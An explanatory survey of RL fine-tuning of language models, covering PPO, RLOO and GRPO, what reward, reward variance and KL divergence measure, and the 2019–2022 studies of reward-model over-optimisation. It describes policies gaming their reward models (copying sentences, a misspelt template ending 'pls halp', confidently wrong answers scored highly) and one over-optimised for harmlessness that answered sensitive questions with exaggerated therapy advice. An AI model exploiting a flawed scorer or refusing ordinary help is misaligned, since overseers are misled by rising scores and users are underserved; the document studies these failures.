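# Reward, reward variance and KL divergence as measures of stability and over-optimisation in RL fine-tuning of language models

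## What is trained and what is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate chosen responses to instructions. Both of these earlier stages give every token in the training text the same weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, while RL replaces that constant weight with a score.

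In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict people's choices between pairs of responses. For mathematics and programming, a program can often score responses by checking the final answer or running tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

RL fine-tuning can break down, with scores crashing or text turning to gibberish. It can also run smoothly towards the wrong goal. To monitor training, researchers mostly track the reward, its variance, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from where it started. Each term can refer to more than one quantity, so published figures are harder to compare than they look.

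### The training loop and its objective

A training step starts with a prompt, say a maths question. The model in training, which RL researchers call the policy, defines a probability for every possible response to that prompt. It samples several responses, or rollouts, and the reward function scores them. The training code then subtracts a baseline from each reward, roughly the score this policy could expect on this prompt. The difference is the advantage. Writing x for the prompt, y for a response, A for its advantage and π(y|x) for the probability the policy gives it, the update moves the weights along the average of

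A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

Rewards are often all positive, so without the baseline the update would push up the probability of every sampled response, and learning would depend on small differences between large pushes. A baseline that does not depend on the response being scored removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update.

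RLHF methods usually maximise an objective with two terms:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r] is the average reward, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the supervised checkpoint the run began from. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. Wang and colleagues derive the gradient and find that the penalty amounts to giving each response a reward of r − β · log(π/π_ref) instead of r. Differentiating the logarithm adds another term, but it vanishes because probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.05, a response whose log-probability is 20 nats higher than under the reference loses one point of reward. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so one nat means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

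Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the KL penalty on drift crucial because the text loses coherence when only a reward model guides the training. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters among the symptoms of this loss.

Lambert also derives the policy that maximises the objective exactly:

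π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal result of training is therefore the reference model tilted towards reward, and a smaller β tilts it more steeply. How much a given β allows depends heavily on the starting model, though. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the consequences for a target of 90 per cent correct. A model that starts at 10 per cent needs β ≈ 0.23, one that starts at 50 per cent needs β ≈ 0.45, and one already at 90 per cent needs an infinite β, meaning no change at all. Two experiments with the same β and different starting models have not applied the same restraint.

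Many recent runs use no KL penalty (β = 0). The penalty became less common as the field moved from human preferences to verifiable rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Zero is also the default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the open-source training library TRL. The trainer logs KL from the reference only when β is nonzero, so by default it doesn't record how far the model has drifted.

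### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO form the advantage

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward will follow from a given point. In a language model that point is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so each token gets its own advantage A, based on how far the subsequent reward exceeds the prediction. PPO also takes several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, during which the policy moves away from the version that produced them. To limit this movement, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between each token's current probability and its probability under the older version, and maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), with ε typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more probable,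 raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Because the objective takes the minimum, changes in the wrong direction, such as making that token less probable, still count in full. On seven robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same algorithm with no limit averaged −0.39, a figure lowered by one task on which it did far worse than random.

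RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, does without the value network. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the reward in RLHF arrives only when the response is complete, so the whole response may as well count as a single action. The method samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one:

A_i = r_i − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. If four responses to a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of 1 and the others each get −1/3.

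GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), whose developers wanted to avoid the cost of a value network about as large as the policy. It too samples a group of responses per prompt (64 in the original experiments), but subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

GRPO gives every token in the response that same advantage and keeps PPO's clipping. *DeepSeekMath* also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss as a separate term, with β = 0.04. For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. The rewards 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, whereas RLOO would give the best of those four an advantage of only 0.01. GRPO can therefore make as large an update for a trivial difference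 in score as for a large one. Under either method, a prompt on which all responses score the same provides no learning signal, since every advantage is zero.

### Reward

Nearly every paper plots a reward curve, but these curves can measure different things. For example, the plotted reward may or may not include the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* separately logs the reward model's score and that score minus the KL penalty. The two can move in opposite directions if the score rises more slowly than the penalty.

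Training reward is the average score on the prompts used in training. Held-out reward applies the same scorer to prompts the policy has never trained on, and a gap between the two is a sign of memorisation. Held-out prompts don't expose a faulty scorer, however. Detecting one requires comparing proxy reward, the score that training maximises, with gold reward, the score an experimenter treats as the truth. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the two as separate functions, an unknown "ground truth" that reflects what people want and a reward model that approximates it. Since the real ground truth is unavailable, experiments use a substitute such as human raters, a larger reward model or a held-out test.

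For example, Hugging Face tested its PPO code by training a one-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task against a learned reward model. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's output 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for the supervised model it started from. The judge served as the gold standard here, though it is itself only a proxy for human readers. Verifiable rewards are also proxies, though usually better ones, because a program that checks the final answer does not check the reasoning behind it.

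### Four quantities that go by "reward variance"

Within-prompt reward variance is the spread of scores among different responses to one prompt. Razin and colleagues define it as

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])²]

with y and y′ both drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses, so it measures how well the scorer tells apart the responses this policy actually writes. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p it is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. It also depends on units: doubling every reward quadruples it, so comparing two reward models means putting them on a common scale first.

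The meaning of a logged reward standard deviation can also change between software versions. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation defined `reward_std` as the average standard deviation within each prompt's group. The newer version computes it over the full batch, so it also includes differences between easy and hard prompts. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, the older number would be 0 and the newer one about 0.5, even though GRPO would have no reward differences within a group to learn from. The newer trainer also logs the share of samples whose group has no spread, which would reveal this case.

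A second quantity is how much the reward curve fluctuates from one training step to the next. Some of this fluctuation reflects changes in the policy, and some is sampling noise. With 64 independent pass-or-fail responses per step and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the batch average has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points even if the policy does not change. Smoothing the curve hides the fluctuation, and the amount of smoothing varies between papers.

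Across-seed spread is the standard deviation of a final result over repeated runs that differ only in their random seed. It is the right measure for judging claims that one method beats another. *QLPO* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten reasoning, repeated its training with three seeds on a model with seven billion parameters. GRPO reached an average accuracy of 68.7 ± 0.5 and QLPO 69.0 ± 0.4, so the difference in accuracy is smaller than the spread between seeds. The difference in response length is larger than the spread, with 9,256 tokens for GRPO and 6,753 for QLPO, and spreads of about 1,000 and 800. However, three seeds are few for estimating a spread.

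The variance of the gradient estimate is how much the update would change if the same policy drew a new set of rollouts. Baselines are meant to reduce it, and RL researchers often mean this when they say "variance" without further explanation. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with the quantity they study, the variance of reward within a prompt. High gradient variance makes learning noisy, whereas high within-prompt variance gives the policy something to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that learning slows when within-prompt variance is low, however accurate the reward model is.

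Papers do mix these meanings. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of multilingual tool use, tracks "reward variance per update" as a stability metric, which could mean the spread of rewards within a batch or the change in reward between batches. It attributes GRPO's stability to normalisation within groups, which it describes in one passage as reducing "reward variance" and in the next as reducing "gradient variance". Only the second can be right as worded, because the normalisation happens after the rewards are assigned and cannot change how spread out they were.

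### KL divergence: two kinds of drift, two units

KL from the reference is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree. Because the responses are sampled from the policy, KL grows large when the policy often writes text that was improbable under the reference, but responses the policy has stopped writing contribute almost nothing to it. Training code estimates KL from samples, and the choice of estimator also has consequences.

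Policy drift per update is the distance from the current policy to the recent version that produced the rollouts, and it restarts from zero with each new batch. PPO's clipping acts on this drift but does not limit the total distance from the reference. In the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the first update on one task moved the policy by a KL of about 0.02. Updates in RLHF also seem to be small, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the KL penalty "in spirit" to PPO's limit on each update. The comparison is partly fair, but a policy can end up far from the reference after many small steps in one direction, or close to it after large steps back and forth. Hugging Face's PPO code logs both distances under separate names, with a warning that they are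 not the same.

A "KL penalty" can penalise distance from either the reference model or the rollout policy. *DeepSeekMath* penalised distance from the reference with β = 0.04. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used the same β for a GRPO baseline, but its controlled experiments trained models from scratch without a reference model, so the penalty applied to distance from the rollout policy. The reference can also change during training. In *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative form of GRPO, the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round, which resets the measured KL to zero without changing the model.

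KL from the reference model, used carefully, is a better common scale for comparing runs than the number of training steps. *GOPO* (2026) measures the KL that a 1.7-billion-parameter model accumulates in 500 steps, then stops models with four and eight billion parameters when they reach the same value, which took them roughly half as many steps. If the models had been compared at step 500 instead, the larger ones would have drifted much further from their reference models than the smallest one had.

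Reported KL values also differ in their units, because some code sums the log-ratio over all the tokens of a response and other code averages it per token. At 0.05 nats per token, a typical token is about 5 per cent more probable under the policy than under the reference. Over a response of 400 tokens this adds up to 20 nats, a factor of nearly 500 million in the probability of the whole response. In TRL, the PPO trainer sums the penalty over the response, while the GRPO code in *grpo_trainer.py* logs an average over tokens. "KL = 0.05" in one paper and "KL = 20" in another may therefore describe the same amount of drift. Converting between them requires the response length, which often changes during training. If responses grow from 400 to 1,200 tokens at a steady 0.05 nats per token, KL per response rises from 20 to 60 nats while the per-token curve stays flat.

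Training logs often also include policy entropy, the average negative log-probability of what the policy samples. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many continuations and near zero when it almost always produces the same output.

### Instability and over-optimisation

Instability is a failure of the optimisation process. When training is unstable, reward may swing widely or fall and not recover, responses may suddenly shrink or degenerate, or identical set-ups may give very different results depending on the random seed. *RPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on a seven-billion-parameter model in which response length collapsed at around step 200. It also reports that accuracy fell after GRPO training, by 8.6 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

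A run can become unstable even if the reward is perfect. Hugging Face describes one cause, which is that many set-ups generate rollouts with fast inference software but compute gradients with separate training software, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This biases the gradient, which can destabilise the run.

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but the higher proxy scores no longer reflect progress towards the goal. One of Lambert's examples is a chatbot whose answers grow longer and more confident without becoming more helpful.

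A smooth run can therefore be badly over-optimised, because reward can climb steadily and the policy can change only modestly per update while it learns to exploit a flawed scorer. A run can also be unstable without being over-optimised. In *Target Policy Optimization*, the GRPO baseline's error rose during training instead of falling when it was run without the KL term on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Such a run has not over-optimised anything, because the reward it was trained on did not increase.

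Instability and over-optimisation also require different evidence. Instability tends to show in the training log. Over-optimisation shows there only if the log includes a second score to compare with the proxy reward. A large KL divergence is not conclusive, since Lambert notes that it may also indicate a bug or a broken model. Reading the output is not always conclusive either. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. The output looks like that of a collapsed run, although the reward is still rising.

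## The first measurements against human judgement, 2019–2022

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and then Anthropic published three experiments that compared reward and KL divergence with human judgements. All three used PPO to train policies against a reward model learned from human preferences, and measured how far training had gone by the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy per response.

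### A penalty that adjusts itself

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction for 24 tokens, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive one. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles. Paid labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices. They rescaled the reward model's output so that scores for the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

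The KL penalty in this design kept the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the fiction tasks it was also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A fixed β turned out to be a poor way of setting the distance. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. More KL generally buys more reward, so if one seed ends at 12 nats and another at 6, the first will probably score higher even though nothing about the method has changed. The researchers therefore let β vary during some runs so as to hold KL near a chosen target. At each step, the training code computes

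e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.03. KL is 50 per cent above the target, so the error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2. The new β is 0.03 × 1.02 = 0.0306. If KL later drops to 5.7 nats, the error is −0.05 and β shrinks by half a per cent. No single step can change β by more than 2 per cent, so one noisy KL estimate has little effect, but doubling β takes about 35 steps.

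The KL targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. The researchers kept β fixed for the summaries, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

When β is fixed, KL is a result of the run, but the controller should bring KL close to its target by design, so β becomes the quantity to watch in the training log. If β keeps climbing, the controller needs an ever larger penalty to keep KL near the target.

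Ziegler and colleagues tested training without a KL penalty on a mock task in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labellers. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive. The policy reached a mean reward of about +8.0, equivalent to 99.97 per cent confidence that the text was positive. But it produced gibberish, with runs such as "easily easily easily", that was nearly the same whatever passage came before it. Rewarding high entropy instead of penalising KL gave more varied gibberish with the same score, so the failure was not visible from the reward curve alone in either run.

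Even when the policy stayed fluent, the classifier was a weak proxy for human judgement. In 77 per cent of cases, labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the one trained on the classifier.

### Stale labels and bad labels

A KL target limits how far the policy moves from the text that the reward model learned from. Collecting new labels during training addresses the same problem by retraining the reward model on what the policy currently writes. Ziegler and colleagues compared training with and without new labels. On the fiction tasks, new labels made no visible difference, and the two versions split the votes 50–50 on one task and 48–52 on the other. For summaries, the version with continuously updated labels won on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit). The version without updated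 labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

The updated version had a different fault. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles. Labellers nevertheless preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. They also preferred a trivial baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the trained model's summaries. The researchers suggest that labellers in a hurry may have rewarded copying because it is quick to check and usually accurate. Researchers and labellers chose the same best response out of four only 38 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent between researchers and 25 per cent by chance.

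The gold reward in this experiment was itself a faulty proxy. The policy satisfied the labellers, but they were rewarding the wrong thing, and no one could have detected this from the reward or KL curves.

An accident in the same project shows that a KL penalty guarantees little beyond fluent text. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting model wrote natural English while optimising for the lowest possible rating. Because the labelling instructions called for very low ratings on sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

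### Ratings that rise and then fall

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI first worked to improve the quality of the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. On a subset of pairwise comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and their summaries were compared with those written by the posts' authors. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback beat these reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size.

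The team then tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the model's scores become useless. They trained PPO policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model at a range of β values, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

The resulting graph plots the share of summaries preferred to the reference against KL from the supervised model, which measures the degree of optimisation. One curve shows the labellers' actual choices and another shows the reward model's predictions. The reward model's scores are log-odds, so a lead of 2 points over the reference means a predicted win rate of 88 per cent. The labellers' ratings improve under light optimisation, but with more optimisation they fall behind the prediction and then drop. Eventually the reward model becomes anti-correlated with human preference,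 so that summaries with higher scores tend to be worse. Each point is a separately trained policy, so the curve compares penalty strengths rather than stages of a single run.

A policy's KL divergence from its starting point is very sensitive to β. Among the policies that the team trained against this reward model, β = 0.10 gave a KL of 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19.0, so halving β from 0.10 multiplied the KL by five. A β of 0.05 gave 18.0 nats with the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and 14.0 when both policy and reward model had 6.7 billion parameters.

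The team published samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the supervised model was about 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, that is more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token roughly 180 times as probable as it was under the supervised model. The summaries still convey the gist of each post, but nearly all of them follow one bizarre template. The summary of a post about a broken fridge complains that a landlord "stubbornly postponees" the repair, and the summaries of posts about gymnastics and about an employee watching Netflix use the same misspelt verb. Most of the summaries contain a string of question marks and the phrase "negatively effecting", and many end with "pls halp".

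That plea may come from the training data, since most of the posts were from relationship forums, where people ask for advice. When the team tested a later reward model of the same size on a forum for embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to a reference summary raised its score about two times out of three, although it made the summary worse. A small bias like this hardly matters while the policy writes ordinary summaries, but a strongly optimised policy can learn to exploit it routinely.

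Optimising for ROUGE, a standard automatic metric, failed in the same way as optimising for a learned reward model. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues optimised it with best-of-n, drawing up to 2,048 summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality as judged by humans peaked sooner than it did under the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

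ROUGE also became less informative as the policies improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on pairs from the model trained with human feedback it agreed only about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's agreement with labellers fell too, from 70 to 62 per cent. Some of that decline came from harder comparisons, since the labellers' agreement with one another fell from 71 to 60 per cent.

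Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL from the starting model has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 2,048 this is only 6.6 nats, so ROUGE failed while the KL was still small. The team found that best-of-n and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at equal average reward, but the PPO policy had a larger KL from the supervised model. Part of PPO's KL came from changes that raised neither the score nor the quality. A KL threshold for over-optimisation taken from PPO runs therefore cannot be applied directly to best-of-n.

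### Two reward models from one set of labels

Human ratings at every stage of training are slow and expensive to collect. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried a cheaper check, modelled on the use of held-out data in supervised learning. They had about 140,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful, or the more harmful, of two chatbot replies. They split these in half at random and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward for PPO, while the other, the test reward model, only scored the policy's responses.

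Only differences between a reward model's scores have meaning, so the researchers first subtracted each model's average score on a common held-out set. When one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply 73 per cent of the time.

The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model scored the policy higher on average than the test model did. The researchers repeated the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each with test reward models of all seven sizes. The scores eventually diverged in every case, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

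To see what the gap measures, write each score as a sum. Let q be the quality that careful people would see in a response, s an error that both reward models make, and e₁ and e₂ the errors peculiar to each:

training score = q + s + e₁

test score = q + s + e₂

Subtracting the second score from the training score leaves e₁ − e₂, because q and the shared error s cancel out. PPO pushes up everything in the training score, including e₁, but has no systematic effect on e₂. A growing gap is therefore good evidence that the policy is exploiting errors that one reward model learned from its half of the data. If the policy learns to exploit s instead, both scores rise together, the gap stays at zero, and the run looks healthy while q stagnates or falls.

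The two reward models could easily have shared errors, because they started from the same pretraining. They were also trained on judgements from the same pool of crowdworkers, who compared replies from largely the same 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures make the test inconclusive, and they describe errors that would probably appear in both halves. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The reward models could also give high scores to replies that were polished but inaccurate. In one test pair written by people, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other confidently states that there are 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the confident reply much higher.

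The gap can also mislead in the other direction, because it opens as soon as the training score rises faster than the test score, even if the test score is still rising. A gap alone shows that part of the gain is spurious, but real quality may still be improving.

In a later run, the Anthropic team compared reward with people's choices by having crowdworkers chat with snapshots of the model taken during training. People's preference for the model grew, but by less than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of the shortfall came from a change of prompts rather than from the policy exploiting the reward model. The predictions were based on existing conversations to which the policy added one final reply, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations with the same reward model, the predictions came much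 closer to the workers' choices.

A single average can also hide over-optimisation on part of the task. Early in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy when they expressed the slightest displeasure. When the researchers scored helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, they found that the policy's harmlessness score was in the extreme upper tail of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score was still well inside the range. They concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness.

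### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's score for the same runs against √KL and found that it rose almost linearly for much of training. Policies of different sizes, trained and scored with the same reward models, followed roughly parallel lines. On this pattern, doubling the gain in reward requires four times the KL.

Their explanation treats training as a small change, of size δ, to the starting model. The starting model had not been trained on this reward, so there is no reason to expect its reward to be at a maximum, and a small change in the right direction raises reward in proportion to δ. KL starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to δ². Reward therefore grows in proportion to √KL.

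In a simple example, a model can give only two answers, A and B, and starts by choosing each half of the time. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. Raising the probability of A from 50 to 55 per cent raises the average reward by 0.05 and produces a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.005 nats. Raising it to 60 per cent doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to about 0.020 nats.

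Bai and colleagues infer from the straight line that most RLHF training stays in this regime of small changes. Larger changes can produce the same line, which weakens the inference. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gains σ · √(2 · KL) over the reference at any KL divergence. Bai and colleagues also note a similar pattern in the best-of-n results of Stiennon and colleagues, and suggest that RL may be doing much the same as sampling repeatedly from the starting model and keeping the best responses.

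They proposed several uses for the line, all labelled as conjecture. If the lines for different model sizes are parallel, researchers could predict a large model's reward from a run on a small one. A departure from the line might mark the point at which training stops selecting among existing behaviours and starts to teach new ones. The line might also be an upper bound on the reward available at a given KL.

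These results concern the proxy reward, which can keep rising linearly with √KL while the policy's real quality falls. Later work also fitted formulas in √KL to gold reward.

Anthropic's runs also had almost no KL penalty. The coefficient was 0.001, so even a drift of 100 nats lowered the reward by only 0.1 points, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, had got gibberish from a run with no penalty. The two set-ups differ in too many ways, including model size and the kind of reward, to isolate a cause. Stability was still a problem at Anthropic, particularly for small models, and the team cut some runs short because of it. The team suspected that the reward models were unreliable on the cruder text of small models because they had been trained on replies from 52-billion-parameter models.

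### Too few labels for a curve

To compare two summarisation models, Ziegler and colleagues had three labellers judge the summaries of each of 1,024 articles or posts, for a total of 3,072 judgements. At that rate, a curve with 20 checkpoints and five seeds would need more than 300,000 judgements, five times as many as they used to train their largest reward models. They ran five seeds only on the mock task, where they used a smaller model and a classifier scored the text instead of human labellers. Elsewhere they left out error bars because they had no estimate of the randomness between training runs, the largest source of variance.

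Chance variation between training runs may have been large. On Reddit, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. Sampling 1,024 posts gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to explain a result ten points below an even split. Because there was only one run of each, it is impossible to tell whether more labels made the model worse or the runs differed for reasons unrelated to the number of labels.

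Stiennon and colleagues had better labels but needed similar resources. Their training data took thousands of hours of labelling, and RL on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Their PPO curve comes from policies trained against one reward model. It shows that human ratings can peak and then fall, but not how the position of the peak depends on the size of the reward model or the number of labels used to train it. Bai and colleagues could plot dense curves for policies and reward models of seven sizes because they scored the policies with a second reward model, which takes little compute to run. To map the peak in the same detail, researchers needed a gold score that took as little compute as the proxy and did not share its errors.

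## A controlled experiment with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated its scores as the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. They could then measure gold reward throughout each run and fit equations to the curves.

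### The set-up

The prompts and models came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. The gold reward model was InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons by having a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelling the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10 per cent of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that had barely beaten chance.

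The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and in some experiments a 6-billion-parameter one. They used either PPO, with no KL penalty except in an experiment on the penalty itself, or best-of-n, which keeps whichever of n responses the proxy scores highest. The gold model only scored the results. Afterwards the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

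The design measures departures from the gold model's scores, so the gold model's own errors count as correct. In one of the paper's samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picks an answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

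Errors that the proxy inherits from the gold model create no gap between the two models' scores. The same is true of errors shared by Bai and colleagues' two reward models. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method can therefore give only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

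### Two formulas for the rise and fall

As optimisation went on, gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold curves if the horizontal axis is d = √KL, with KL measured per response. For best-of-n the formula is

R_bon = d(α − βd)

and for RL it is

R_RL = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which usually has the same symbol and was zero in these runs.

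Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak reward of β · exp(α/β − 1), or β times the distance travelled.

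With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the RL curve peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72, where KL is about 7.4 nats and the gold reward is about 1.36. At about 55 nats, the policy scores no better than it did before training. Whatever the coefficients, RL loses its whole gain at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL of the peak, and best-of-n loses it at 4 times.

The RL formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, which needed a third coefficient and fitted best when it closely resembled the logarithm.

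The formula for the KL of best-of-n, which Stiennon and colleagues had already used, follows from a short argument. Rank all the responses the initial policy could give by proxy reward, and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a randomly sampled response is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The best of n samples has probability density n · u^(n−1), and the log-ratio to the initial policy is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

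KL_bon = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers and one scores higher, best-of-n gives the better one almost every time as n grows, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For one-in-a-billion responses, this bound is 0.002 nats at n = 1,000 but about 7 nats at n = 60,000, which is too loose to be useful. The KL values at the far end of the best-of-n curve are more reliable for prompts that call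 for long answers, because a paragraph of free text is usually far less probable than one in a billion, while an answer as short as "A sponge" is not.

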